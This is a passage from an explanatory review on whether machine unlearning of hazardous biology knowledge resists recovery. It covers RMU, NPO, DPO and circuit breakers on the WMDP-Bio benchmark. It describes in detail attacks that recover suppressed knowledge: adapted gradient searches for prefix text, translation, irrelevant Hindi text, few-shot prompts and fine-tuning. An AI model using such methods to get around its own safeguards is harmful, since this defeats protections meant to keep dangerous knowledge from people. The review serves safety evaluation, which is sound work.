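# How well machine unlearning withstands prompts, fine-tuning and direct edits to a model, and what this means for certification

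## What unlearning is meant to remove and who might try to recover it

Machine unlearning is a family of methods for removing chosen knowledge from a trained machine-learning model while keeping the rest. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to the European Union's "right to be forgotten", which lets people demand that companies delete their personal data. Researchers wanted a way to honour such demands without retraining the whole model. Developers of language models have since used the same idea to try to remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to modify viruses or attack computer networks. Some people may want to recover that knowledge.

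A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The *weights* are the numbers, usually billions of them, that define the function. Training sets them, and they stay the same from one user to the next. *Activations* are the intermediate numbers that the model computes from a prompt, layer by layer, so they differ with every prompt. *Fine-tuning* is further training, on a smaller collection of texts, that adjusts the existing weights. Many unlearning methods are themselves a kind of fine-tuning, so more fine-tuning may undo their effects.

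Developers train their models to refuse dangerous questions, but the models still have the knowledge, and people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer anyway. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, argued that a model without the knowledge would be safer than one trained to withhold it, because a jailbreak would have nothing to extract. Developers can also keep dangerous texts out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this for models of 6.9 billion weights, but it requires training a new model and doesn't help with one that already exists.

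Developers specify what an unlearning method should remove with a *forget set* of texts whose content should go and a *retain set* of texts whose content should stay. Li and colleagues' method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), pushes a model's activations on forget-set text towards a fixed random vector. For biology, their forget set contained research papers that had provided material for their test questions. They also compiled a retain set of general biology papers, but used Wikipedia articles instead because RMU worked better when the two sets had little in common. However, a general sample of Wikipedia doesn't mark the boundary between dangerous and textbook virology.

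### Suppression and removal

Knowledge is *removed* if the weights no longer store it, and *suppressed* if they still store it but something blocks its use. An example from *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) illustrates why the two are hard to tell apart. Suppose a tester asks two models whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 (the correct answer) or 1949. The first model never saw the date in training, so it guesses, and picks 1949. The second saw the date many times but then went through an unlearning procedure that scrambles its activations whenever the organization comes up, and it also picks 1949. Over a hundred such questions, both models would get about fifty right, and the tester couldn't tell from the answers which model was which. The difference appears only when someone intervenes on the models. If the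 scrambling were undone, the second model would answer 1948, but the first would still be guessing.

Deeb and Roger turn this thought into a definition. Take a question whose answer nobody could work out from general knowledge, and let Y be the true answer. Now imagine that history, and the training texts with it, had gone the other way. If unlearning has removed the fact, the final weights should not differ predictably between the two cases. Write θ for the weights after the original training and U for the unlearning procedure. Removal then requires

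I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In practice Deeb and Roger estimate this by attacking the model: they retrain it on some of the unlearned facts and check whether other, independent facts come back. If they do, the weights held them all along. The inference is much weaker in the other direction. A failed attack may mean that the knowledge is gone, or only that a better attack was needed.

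Probing a model's activations also doesn't settle whether unlearning has removed the knowledge. Li and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to predict the right answer from a model's activations, on models after RMU. The probes did little better than guessing, which they took as a sign that RMU does more than mask knowledge superficially. Deeb and Roger object that a probe can find only information that reaches the activations. Jailbreaks still worked on RMU models, so the weights must have held information that the probes missed.

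Bogen and colleagues use the two words differently. For them, removal means taking out the influence of particular training examples, ideally by retraining without them, and suppression means controlling the model's outputs. Under any definition, even complete removal of specific information would not guarantee that a capability has gone, because models generalize. A model retrained without a single copyrighted picture of Spiderman might still produce something that looks like Spiderman. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) make the same point about dangerous capabilities, noting that a model that has lost a chemical synthesis route may rebuild it from the harmless chemistry it keeps.

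Most evidence so far suggests that unlearning suppresses knowledge rather than removing it. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a growing body of work in which unlearning does not survive later training, and notes that even methods built to resist such training leave the knowledge in the model's weights. A survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), warns that stronger suppression does not necessarily mean better removal. A method can lower a test score to chance while leaving much of the targeted knowledge in the weights.

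### What WMDP-Bio measures

The score usually comes from WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark that Li and colleagues released in 2024. It has 1,273 questions with four options each, so guessing scores 25% on average. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one. The writers deliberately left out the most dangerous material, since publishing it would help people who want to cause harm. The questions instead cover knowledge that is closely related to that material, leads up to it or is a component of it.

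The prompt shows the question with its options labelled A to D, and the tester records whichever of the four letters the model rates most probable as the next token, without waiting for a written reply. If the model puts 60% on a word that would open a refusal, 20% on B, 10% on C and 5% each on A and D, the tester records B. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, read answers this way to detect knowledge in models that decline to answer.

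The multiple-choice format itself has much the same effect. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, gave two open models the benchmark's questions, once with the options and several times as open questions. They looked at the most likely token overall, not just the four letters, so this time a refusal could count. Llama-3.1-8B still chose a letter almost every time, even on questions it refused in most of its ten open-ended runs, and it was right about as often on those questions as on ones it never refused. The score therefore reflects what a model knows, which is the right thing to measure for unlearning, but it gives very little information about whether the model would tell a user.

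Multiple-choice accuracy is an imperfect measure of knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46%. They also had three other language models guess from the options alone, and removed the 405 questions these models got right, leaving 868. A rise from 30% to 45% after an attack could therefore reflect recovered knowledge of biology or skill at taking tests. A model with no special knowledge but ordinary skill at multiple choice might well score above 25%, so a score at chance may mean that unlearning has also disrupted how the model handles such questions. In one comparison that fits this reading, models never trained on the dangerous texts scored slightly higher on the 868 harder questions than models that were trained on them and then put through an unlearning method that scrambles activations.

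The benchmark also doesn't measure the ability to do harm. Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but that a high score doesn't make a model unsafe, since it may be unable to combine what it knows in the right order. They have some evidence that scores on the public questions reflect knowledge of more dangerous material. They withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and Zephyr-7B, a chat model with 7 billion weights, scored about the same on these as on the public set, both before and after RMU. This test covered only one model and a small set of questions, and it didn't examine whether a model that can answer them can help someone build a weapon.

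Newer models also score higher before unlearning, so there is more to remove and more that could be recovered. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports scores between 78.1% and 86.4% for four open models, whereas much of the work on recovery used models with 7 or 8 billion weights that started at 64% to 70%.

A method that wrecked the whole model would also bring WMDP-Bio down to 25%, so researchers need a second test, of the knowledge that should remain. They usually use MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects from law to physics. In Li and colleagues' experiments, RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's overall MMLU score by only one point, from 58.1% to 57.1%, but the model's accuracy on the virology questions fell from 52.4% to roughly the level of guessing, a real loss for people who study viruses. Because such losses can barely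 change the overall score, O'Brien and colleagues report high-school and college biology separately from the 53 subjects outside biology.

MMLU can also miss damage to ordinary writing. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared eight unlearning methods on a model that scored 64% on MMLU. Two of the methods lowered that score to 52% and 54%, which looks like moderate harm. On MT-Bench, which grades longer replies in conversation, the same two methods lowered the model's score from 0.78 out of 1 to 0.13 and 0.12. The resulting models could still answer many multiple-choice questions, but they often struggled to write fluent text.

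### What an attacker can reach

How much this matters depends on what the person trying to recover the removed material can do to the model. Each level of access in the table includes the ones above it.

| Access | What the attacker controls | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | The text that goes into the model | Prompt attacks, which change only that text |
| Fine-tuning service | Also the examples on which the provider trains a custom copy | Fine-tuning attacks, within the provider's rules |
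| Full weights | The model itself | Fine-tuning without limits, and direct edits to weights or activations |

Someone who can only send prompts has the same access as an ordinary user of a chatbot or a paid programming interface. Che and colleagues point out that there are more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. No tester can try them all, so the worst behaviour that testers find by prompting is only a lower bound on how badly the model can behave. Users can also paste in a document and ask about it. O'Brien and colleagues found that models with no training on a topic could answer questions about it when the prompt contained the relevant passage. This is a risk, but it isn't recovery, because the user already had the information.

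A fine-tuning service lets customers send in examples and get a custom model that runs on the provider's machines. Li and colleagues leave later fine-tuning out of their case for unlearning because the provider can always run unlearning again just before deploying the custom model. They acknowledge that RMU does not stop an attacker who fine-tunes a published model. A successful fine-tuning attack on RMU is therefore a problem for open models, but it does not refute their claim about closed ones, as long as the provider does rerun unlearning before deployment.

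An attacker who has the full weights, whether the developer published them or someone stole them, can keep trying new attacks because nobody can recall the copies. In some of their tests, Łucki and colleagues also give the attacker the original model from before unlearning. A real attacker with that model wouldn't need to attack the unlearned one, but using it in tests helps reveal what the unlearned weights still contain. They also describe ways to do without the original model.

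Che and colleagues see a use for attacks on a model's weights as tests even where users will only type prompts. Engineers test a bridge or a building with more load than they expect it to carry. Similarly, a successful attack on the weights may be a sign that prompts nobody has found yet would also work. Designers of a certificate with tiers based on what users of a deployed model can do to it would have to decide how far to rely on such evidence.

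### The recovered share

Comparing attacks calls for a common scale. Raw accuracy won't do, because models start from different scores and unlearning takes them down by different amounts. The *recovered share* is the accuracy that an attack regains, divided by the accuracy that unlearning took away:

recovered share = (accuracy after the attack − accuracy after unlearning) ÷ (original accuracy − accuracy after unlearning)

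For example, in Łucki and colleagues' tests of Zephyr-7B, RMU lowered the model's WMDP-Bio score from 64.4% to 29.9%, a loss of 34.5 points. They then used an automated search to find text that raised the score to 53.9% when placed before the questions. The attack therefore recovered 24.0 of the 34.5 points, or about 70%. This share is zero if the attack recovers nothing, and it can slightly exceed 100% if the attacked model scores higher than the original.

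Deeb and Roger calculate their "recovery rate" differently. They divide the accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining by the accuracy of the original model after the same retraining, without subtracting the score that was left after unlearning. A plain ratio like this makes attacks look more successful. For Zephyr-7B, it would be 53.9 ÷ 64.4, or 84%, instead of 70%, and it would be 46% before any attack.

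The recovered share is less reliable when the gap between the original and unlearned models' scores is small. With a gap of 34.5 points, a one-point error in the score after the attack moves the share by about 3 percentage points. On the benchmark's cybersecurity questions, RMU took Zephyr-7B from 44.0% to 28.2% in Li and colleagues' tests, so the same error moves the share by more than 6 percentage points. Łucki and colleagues put their biology results first for this reason. The share also leaves out the *attack budget*, which is the data, training steps, computing, skill and access that a test allows the attacker. A 70% share recovered by putting a line of text in front of a question calls for very different precautions from a 70% share recovered by a week of training on virology papers.

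## How RMU and other unlearning methods suppress knowledge

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights in small steps to lower a *loss*, a number that measures how far the model is from what its developers want. Nothing drives training to change what the loss doesn't measure, so the loss limits what an unlearning method can be relied on to remove. The methods in this section use losses that measure either activations or the probabilities of answers. None of these losses has a term for knowledge that stays in the weights without showing up in either.

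### RMU replaces activations with noise

Zephyr-7B has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. Each layer changes the activations, the numbers computed for each token, that it receives from the layer before. RMU makes the activations at one fairly early layer useless whenever the text resembles the forget set.

The loss that Li and colleagues designed has two parts. The forget loss is

L_forget = average of ‖M(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens t of forget-set texts.

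Here M(t) is the chosen layer's activations at token t in the model being trained. The vector u has length 1 and a random direction, which Li and colleagues draw once and keep fixed, and the number c sets the length of the target c·u. The double bars mean length, so the loss is the squared distance between the activations and the target. It would reach zero if every token of every forget-set paper produced the same activations, c·u, which would then carry no information about the paper.

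On its own, this loss would soon ruin the rest of the model, so a retain loss holds other activations in place:

L_retain = average of ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖² over the tokens t of retain-set texts,

where M₀(t) stands for the original model's activations. Training lowers the sum L_forget + α·L_retain, and the number α sets how heavily changes on retain-set text count.

For example, suppose the activations were two numbers long and a token produced (0.3, −0.2) before unlearning. Li and colleagues set c to 6.5 for Zephyr-7B, so if u were (0.6, 0.8), the target would be (3.9, 5.2). For a forget-set token, the loss would start at 3.6² + 5.4², or about 42, and fall as the activations moved towards the target. For a token from Wikipedia, a shift from (0.3, −0.2) to (0.4, −0.2) would have a squared length of only 0.01, but α was 1,200 for this model, so the shift would add 12 to the loss.

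In Zephyr-7B the chosen layer is layer 7, and training changes only the weights of the multilayer perceptrons in layers 5, 6 and 7. Li and colleagues chose the multilayer perceptrons because they think these encode the model's knowledge. The other 29 layers are unchanged.

Li and colleagues apply RMU to early layers because later layers have difficulty processing unusually large activations there. An earlier version of their method pushed activations in a direction meant to resemble those of a novice in the subject. They found that it worked because of the size of the activations, and that a random direction worked just as well. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) found that when activations are close to a random vector, the scores for possible next tokens also become more random, and the model produces wrong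 or meaningless text with low confidence. They also found that if the original activations are already longer than c, as tends to happen in middle and late layers, the forget loss fails to converge and RMU works less well. Their variant, Adaptive RMU, sets the length of the target in proportion to the length of the original activations.

RMU became the usual point of comparison because the alternatives did so much damage to the model. The three older methods that Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr-7B left WMDP-Bio scores between 43.8% and 59.5% and lowered MMLU scores by between 7 and 17 points. RMU brought the WMDP-Bio score to 31.2% and lowered the MMLU score by one point. But neither part of RMU's loss depends on what the later layers store. Li and colleagues concede that RMU changes only three layers and so "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

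### Why a single word can produce gibberish

Łucki and colleagues asked the RMU version of Zephyr-7B how to protect oneself from bacteria. The reply began with sensible advice about washing hands, then misspelled "sanitizer", became incoherent and ended in fragments of a numbered list. Mentioning viruses or pathogens had the same effect. The model was fluent on harmless subjects, but it didn't distinguish between questions from a worried member of the public and questions from someone planning an attack.

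To find where the problem starts, they gave the unlearned model a question about microbes and compared the activations of its tokens at layer 7. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The activations of the first 22 tokens clearly differed from one another. From the 23rd token, "vir" (the beginning of "virulence"), the activations all had a similarity above 0.8 to one another, except for those of a few formatting markers near the end. The original model showed no such jump.

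RMU therefore behaves much like a switch that a trigger word turns on. The noise then persists for the rest of the text, because a model computes each token's activations partly from those of earlier tokens. Łucki and colleagues suggest that replies get steadily worse because a mildly dangerous word leads the model to write more such words, each of which adds noise. This would also help explain why RMU reduced the model's score on MMLU's virology questions to the level of guessing, since a student's question about viruses shares many words with a dangerous one.

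Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model by training it to react to a trigger. In their account, the forget set corresponds to the attacker's training examples, its tokens to the triggers, and the random vector to the planted reaction. Developers don't intend this effect, but one forget-set token in a harmless question can be enough to spoil the answer. Dang and colleagues propose adding slight random noise to the activations on retain-set text during training to make the model less sensitive to stray tokens. This helps ordinary users, but it isn't meant to remove the stored knowledge, which they say current methods "hide rather than erase".

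RMU leaves the 24 layers after layer 7 of Zephyr-7B unchanged. If RMU acts as a switch, these layers receive roughly normal activations whenever the switch stays off, and can work as they did in the original model.

### NPO makes forget-set answers less likely

Negative preference optimization (NPO) works on the model's output. It refines *gradient ascent*, which reverses ordinary training so that each step makes the forget-set texts less probable. Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, because it pushes just as hard on an answer that is already very unlikely as on one that the model still gives. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that models trained this way quickly lose their general abilities and produce gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

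Their replacement has a brake:

L_NPO = (2/β) · average of log(1 + (π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))^β) over the forget set.

Here x is a question and y is the answer that the model should no longer give. π(y|x) is the probability of that answer in the model under training, and π₀(y|x) is its probability in the original model. The loss falls towards zero as the answer becomes less likely than it used to be. The positive number β controls the brake. Compared with gradient ascent, NPO multiplies the push on each answer by

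W = 2r / (1 + r), where r = (π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))^β.

At the start of training the two models agree, so r and W are both 1. If β is 1 and the answer has become a hundred times less likely, W is only 0.02 and further training has little effect on the answer. A smaller β weakens this effect, and as β approaches zero NPO becomes gradient ascent. Łucki and colleagues used a β of 0.05, which gives a W of 0.89 for the same answer. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple classifier, gradient ascent moves the model away from its starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while under NPO the distance grows only with the logarithm of that number.

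They also tested NPO on Llama-2-7B-chat, which they had first taught facts about 200 invented authors. They then tried to make the model forget a tenth of the authors, and compared its outputs with those of a model that had never been taught about that tenth. Only NPO combined with a retain loss, which rewards the model for predicting retain-set answers well, preserved most of the model's general ability while producing outputs statistically indistinguishable from the second model's. When asked about a forgotten author, the model wrote a fluent sentence with the wrong facts, whereas RMU produces gibberish.

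*Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) points out that NPO does not specify what the model should say instead. NPO also doesn't specify how the model should avoid the answer. The loss would be the same whether training erased the fact or left it in place and taught the model to steer away from it just before answering. Comparing the model with one that had never seen the authors can't distinguish these cases either, because the comparison covers only outputs.

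In the paper on backdoors, Dang and colleagues argue that RMU and NPO are more similar than they look. They consider adding a small random vector, with variance μ in each direction, to the activations for a forget-set text. If the prediction loss curves upwards around the original activations, the noise raises it on average by about (μ/2)·Tr(H), where H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives and Tr is the sum of its diagonal entries. The noise therefore makes the answer harder to predict, which NPO does directly. The calculation assumes small noise that averages zero, but RMU's target is a fixed vector that may be far from the original activations, so the result describes RMU only loosely.

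### Representation rerouting turns harmful activations aside

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, extended RMU to harmful replies in general. Their method, representation rerouting, is also known as circuit breaking because it should interrupt a harmful reply while the model is writing it. Its main loss is

L_reroute = average of max(0, cos(M(t), M₀(t))) over harmful texts,

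where cos is the cosine similarity between the new activations and the original ones. It starts at 1, since the two models are identical, and reaches 0 once the new activations are at right angles to the old. Taking the maximum with zero means there is no reward for turning them further. A retain loss keeps activations close to the original on ordinary conversations and on refusals. At first nearly all the weight is on rerouting, but by the end of training the two losses count equally.

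Zou and colleagues removed the user's request from most of the harmful texts, leaving only the reply. They did this so that the model's existing tendency to refuse would not interfere and the new mechanism would respond to the harmful reply itself. They applied the loss at layers 10 and 20.

This loss constrains the direction of the activations but not their length. Zou and colleagues saw the length rise sharply in many cases once the mechanism had taken effect, so the result can resemble RMU. A right angle between the new and original activations also doesn't guarantee that any information has been removed. Rotating all the activations by a fixed ninety degrees would bring the loss to zero and preserve all their information, although the later layers might no longer be able to use it. Training froze the original weights and adjusted only small matrices added alongside them, a common technique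 called low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

Zou and colleagues say they aim to remove the model's ability to produce harmful outputs, which is different from removing its knowledge. In their tests across a range of attacks, the method cut compliance with harmful requests by an average of 87% for one model and 90% for another. Schwinn (2024) warned soon afterwards, in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, that the reported robustness may be overestimated.

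### Refusal training as a comparison

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the method from which Zhang and colleagues derived NPO. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it as a way to train models on human preferences, with no claim to remove knowledge. Each training example has a question x, a preferred reply y_w and a rejected reply y_l. The loss is

L_DPO = −(1/β) · average of log σ(β·log[π(y_w|x) / π₀(y_w|x)] − β·log[π(y_l|x) / π₀(y_l|x)]).

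The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The two terms inside it measure how much more likely each reply has become than it was in the original model, and the loss falls as the gap between them widens. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), this comparison also implicitly constrains the new model to stay close to the original.

In refusal training, the preferred reply is a refusal and the rejected reply is the dangerous answer. Making the refusal ten times more likely has the same effect on the loss as making the answer ten times less likely, so training can reduce the loss without making the dangerous answer any less likely. NPO drops the preferred reply, so its loss falls only when the dangerous answer becomes less likely. Both losses depend only on the model's output probabilities, not on its internal representations.

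### Why hiding knowledge is enough

A model that kept every fact but never expressed any could do as well on these losses as a model that had lost the facts, so none of the losses measures removal in Deeb and Roger's sense.

Retain losses may even favour hiding knowledge over removing it. They penalize changes in how the model processes other text, and a small change that blocks access to the knowledge probably disturbs this less than removing the knowledge from every layer that stores it. A penalty for hidden knowledge would be hard to add because the best test for it is an attack, though some later methods do simulate attacks during training.

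None of this proves that the knowledge is still in the model. A method might remove more than its loss requires, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

### Three protected versions of one model

Łucki and colleagues tested whether unlearning differs from refusal training when someone tries to recover the knowledge. They compared three versions of Zephyr-7B, protected with RMU, NPO and DPO respectively. They count unlearning as a failure if any method can recover much of the lost accuracy, either without changing the weights or by training on data that reveal little or nothing about the answers. The limit on training data matters because a model trained on virology papers may learn virology again rather than recover knowledge it had kept.

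The researchers used the version of RMU that Li and colleagues had published, and trained the NPO and DPO models themselves. NPO and DPO need questions and answers, but the forget and retain sets consist of papers, so the researchers had a language model write about 10,000 four-option questions from each set. In the DPO training, the preferred reply to a dangerous question was one of 80 refusals and the rejected reply was the correct option. For harmless biology questions, the correct option was preferred and the refusal was rejected. NPO lowered the probability of the correct options on the dangerous questions. In early trials, NPO alone severely damaged the model's general abilities, so the researchers added a retain loss based on harmless biology and ordinary conversation.

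Before any attack, the models scored as follows:

| Version of Zephyr-7B | WMDP-Bio | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.4% | 58.1% |
| RMU | 29.9% | 57.1% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.1% |
| DPO | 27.9% | 49.7% |

DPO has the lowest WMDP-Bio score, even though it is not claimed to remove knowledge and Epifantsev and colleagues found that a model trained to refuse can still pick the right letter. The format of the training questions probably explains the low score. Each rejected reply began with the correct letter, so DPO trained the model to make that letter less likely, without similarly lowering the other three. The model would then get the question wrong on a test that compares only the four letters, even if it still knew the answer.

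An early DPO model shows that such a drop can depend on how the prompt is formatted. Łucki and colleagues had trained it only on questions that included the markers separating the turns of a chat. It scored 28.7% on WMDP-Bio with those markers and 46.8% without them, so much of the knowledge was evidently still in the model. For the final versions, they applied the chat format to only half of the training examples, which closed this gap.

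The three methods also lowered MMLU scores by different amounts: one point for RMU, 6.0 for NPO and 8.4 for DPO. Although the DPO model had been trained on biology, it scored only 28.6% on the benchmark's chemistry questions, compared with the 45.8% that Li and colleagues measured for the original model. It may have learned to avoid correct answers to technical questions in general.

The methods are difficult to compare because RMU was trained on running text, while NPO and DPO were trained on questions in the same format as the test. Each method also has only one final biology model, produced after a limited search for good settings. The attacks recovered less accuracy from NPO than from RMU or DPO, which Łucki and colleagues interpret as a sign of deeper unlearning. But NPO also lowered the MMLU score six times as much as RMU did, and this broader damage may explain some of the accuracy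 that the attacks did not recover.

Zephyr-7B dates from 2023 and is weak by current standards, so the exact scores are a poor guide to today's models. The losses are less dated, since papers from 2025 and 2026 still use or describe RMU, NPO and DPO in essentially the same form. A larger model trained on the same loss would be penalized no more for keeping the knowledge it has stored.

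## Recovery by prompts alone

Li and colleagues argued that a jailbreak would have nothing to extract from a model that had unlearned dangerous knowledge. Their first tests of RMU seemed to support this. Other researchers have since recovered much of the knowledge by changing only the prompt, but their success varied with the unlearning method, the kind of prompt and how hard they searched for one that worked.

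### The first tests of RMU

Li and colleagues used Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an automated search for a string of tokens that gets a model to answer a question it would otherwise refuse. The tester chooses the words the answer should begin with. GCG then changes the string, token by token, to make those words more likely.

Li and colleagues took one biology question and one cybersecurity question from the benchmark and reworded them slightly so that Yi-34B, a chat model with 34 billion weights, refused to answer. GCG overcame the refusals in fewer than 50 steps. The RMU version of the model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on one graphics processor. They called this a qualitative experiment and a "signal" of resilience, and two questions aren't enough to support a stronger conclusion.

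Their linear probes did little better than guessing. The probes covered far more questions, with half of the benchmark used for training and the other half for testing, but they can't rule out knowledge that stays in the weights without reaching the activations.

### Why the search failed

GCG can't try every possible change to its string, so it uses a gradient to estimate which changes would help most. Let J be the loss that GCG tries to lower, which is small when the chosen opening is probable, and let e_i be the vector that encodes which token is at position i. GCG computes the gradient of J with respect to e_i and tries the replacements with the largest estimated decrease in J.

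In their analysis of RMU's random vector, Dang and colleagues showed why this breaks down. If unlearning has worked as intended, the activations for dangerous text at RMU's chosen layer are c·u + ε, where ε is a small error. Writing g for the later layers, the gradient becomes

∇J ≈ ∇(J ∘ g)(c·u + ε) ≈ 0.

The vector c·u is the same for every prompt, so replacing a token changes only ε. The more accurately RMU matches its target, the smaller ε becomes, and the less useful the gradient is for choosing GCG's token replacements.

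Dang and colleagues presented this as the reason RMU is robust, and cited Li and colleagues' two-question test in support. However, the derivation shows only that a search that follows the gradient gets no guidance. Such a search can fail even when there is a prompt that would recover the knowledge. The derivation also assumes that the noise is already present, so it doesn't cover a prompt that stops the noise from starting.

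Łucki and colleagues identified two more obstacles. GCG normally puts its string after the question, but later tokens can't change the activations of earlier ones, so the string can't remove noise that the question has already triggered. The RMU model also wrote gibberish when they gave it the start of a correct answer, however much of the answer they supplied. Ordinary GCG tries only to get the model to begin such an answer, so they concluded that it was "doomed to fail" against RMU. They warn that unlearning methods based on noise can look misleadingly good in GCG tests.

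### A search adapted to unlearning

To get around these obstacles, Łucki and colleagues changed the search to look for text that goes before the question, where it can keep the model from recognizing the subject as dangerous. Their search also favours text that brings the unlearned model's activations close to those of the original model, which gives the search a signal to follow when the output is gibberish. They optimized the text on six WMDP-Bio questions that the original model answered correctly and the unlearned model got wrong, then put the same text before every question in the benchmark.

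They ran the test with and without the markers that separate the turns of a chat:

| Version of Zephyr-7B | Plain format: before → after | Recovered share | Chat format: before → after | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% → 53.9% | 70% | 31.7% → 51.4% | 62% |
| NPO | 29.5% → 46.0% | 47% | 32.5% → 49.4% | 55% |
| DPO | 27.9% → 49.0% | 58% | 30.0% → 47.8% | 53% |

Text fitted on six questions can hardly contain the answers to the other 1,267, so the knowledge must have come from the model's weights. The text recovered more of it from the RMU model than from the DPO model, although DPO was meant only to make the model refuse.

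The differences between NPO and DPO are less reliable. NPO looks stronger in the plain format and very slightly weaker in the chat format. Some texts the search found worked in only one format. In the most extreme case, accuracy was 51.4% with the chat markers and 31.2% without them.

### Right letters and wrong answers

Getting the RMU model to write coherently again was fairly easy. Łucki and colleagues found that many of their prompts made it answer fluently and confidently, but the answers were often wrong.

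To see how fluency and accuracy were related, they collected 24 texts of varying strength. They put each one before the benchmark questions, let the RMU model continue, and used the original model to measure how natural the continuation was. Among texts that left accuracy below 40%, more natural continuations went with higher accuracy. Above 40%, this relationship no longer held. In the chat format, the texts that produced the most natural writing had a wide range of accuracies and did not include those with the highest accuracy.

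The 53.9% score is good evidence that RMU left the knowledge in the weights, since a model without it would have stayed near 25%, but it probably overstates how much the attack would help someone who wants to do harm. That person would have no list of options that includes the right answer, and might not be able to tell a confident mistake from a fact. Jailbreak studies that check replies for certain keywords, or ask another model whether a reply complies, may similarly overstate how much an attack helps, because a fluent but false answer would pass.

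### Prompts that people can write by hand

The adapted search needs access to the model's weights. Doshi and Cooper Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tried prompt changes that any chatbot user could make. They translated the questions, rewrote them as poems, replaced technical terms with everyday words, added irrelevant text, or put five solved questions on another subject before the question. They tested RMU and LLMU, an older method that combines gradient ascent with a retain loss, on Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B.

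They report that such prompts raised accuracy by as much as 1,750%. That figure comes from a cybersecurity test where the score rose from 1.0% to 17.8%, which is still below what random guessing would score. They counted unanswered questions as wrong, which is why scores can be this low. They also chose their unlearned models partly for scoring below 20%, which favours models that often fail to answer.

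They did publish the accuracy on answered questions alone, so it is possible to work out how many questions each model answered, and what it would have scored if every unanswered question had counted as a guess worth 25%. For WMDP-Bio, with the most effective prompt for each model, this gives:

| Model | Reported accuracy | Questions answered | Accuracy with guesses for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
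| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 18.5% → 25.4% | 27% → 76% | 36.8% → 31.3% |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 14.6% → 29.3% | 37% → 91% | 30.3% → 31.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, LLMU | 3.0% → 37.4% | 5% → 77% | 26.7% → 43.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 10.8% → 21.3% | 36% → 70% | 26.7% → 28.8% |

The original models scored 66.3% and 71.0%. In three of the four cases, then, the prompt mainly got the model to answer more often, and recovered little or no knowledge. Only Llama-3-8B with LLMU shows a substantial gain. (A different prompt might come out best under this scoring, so the last column may understate what prompts could do.)

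RMU did less well when Doshi and Cooper Stickland used it to remove biology in general, with Wikipedia articles as the forget set. Adding five solved jurisprudence questions to the prompt raised the accuracy of the RMU version of Llama-3-8B on MMLU's biology subjects from 13.6% to 37.6%. When guesses were filled in for unanswered questions, accuracy rose from 28.7% to 40.4%, compared with 69.6% for the original model. RMU's resistance to simple prompts may depend on how narrow the unwanted subject is.

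Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tried many of the same prompts on eight unlearning methods and three model families. They scored every answer in the wrong format as a guess worth 25%, which removes most of the problem. Only about 40% of the RMU model's answers were a single letter, as the format required, but about 40% of those single-letter answers were correct. One would expect this if RMU works like a switch, because some questions would fail to trigger it.

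With this scoring, hand-written prompts barely changed the accuracy of most methods. The clear exception was Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), which trains the model to give unwanted content a lower probability. Placing irrelevant Hindi text before the questions raised ELM's accuracy on Zephyr-7B from about 30% to 57.3%. The original model scored 66.5%, so the Hindi text recovered about 75% of the lost accuracy, as much as Łucki and colleagues' automated search ever achieved. Linear probes also began to find the answers in ELM's activations once the Hindi text was added. Jang and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar tokens disrupt whatever pattern ELM has learned to suppress.

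Jang and colleagues conclude that RMU removes knowledge robustly, but they tried too limited a set of prompts to establish this. Łucki and colleagues had already recovered most of the lost accuracy from an RMU model with a better prompt. Doshi and Cooper Stickland also found that fine-tuning on ordinary web text restored nearly all of the lost accuracy, much of which their prompts had failed to recover. Four of the other methods that resisted Jang and colleagues' prompts had also reduced the models' general ability, which may partly explain why they resisted.

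### Later searches reverse the ranking

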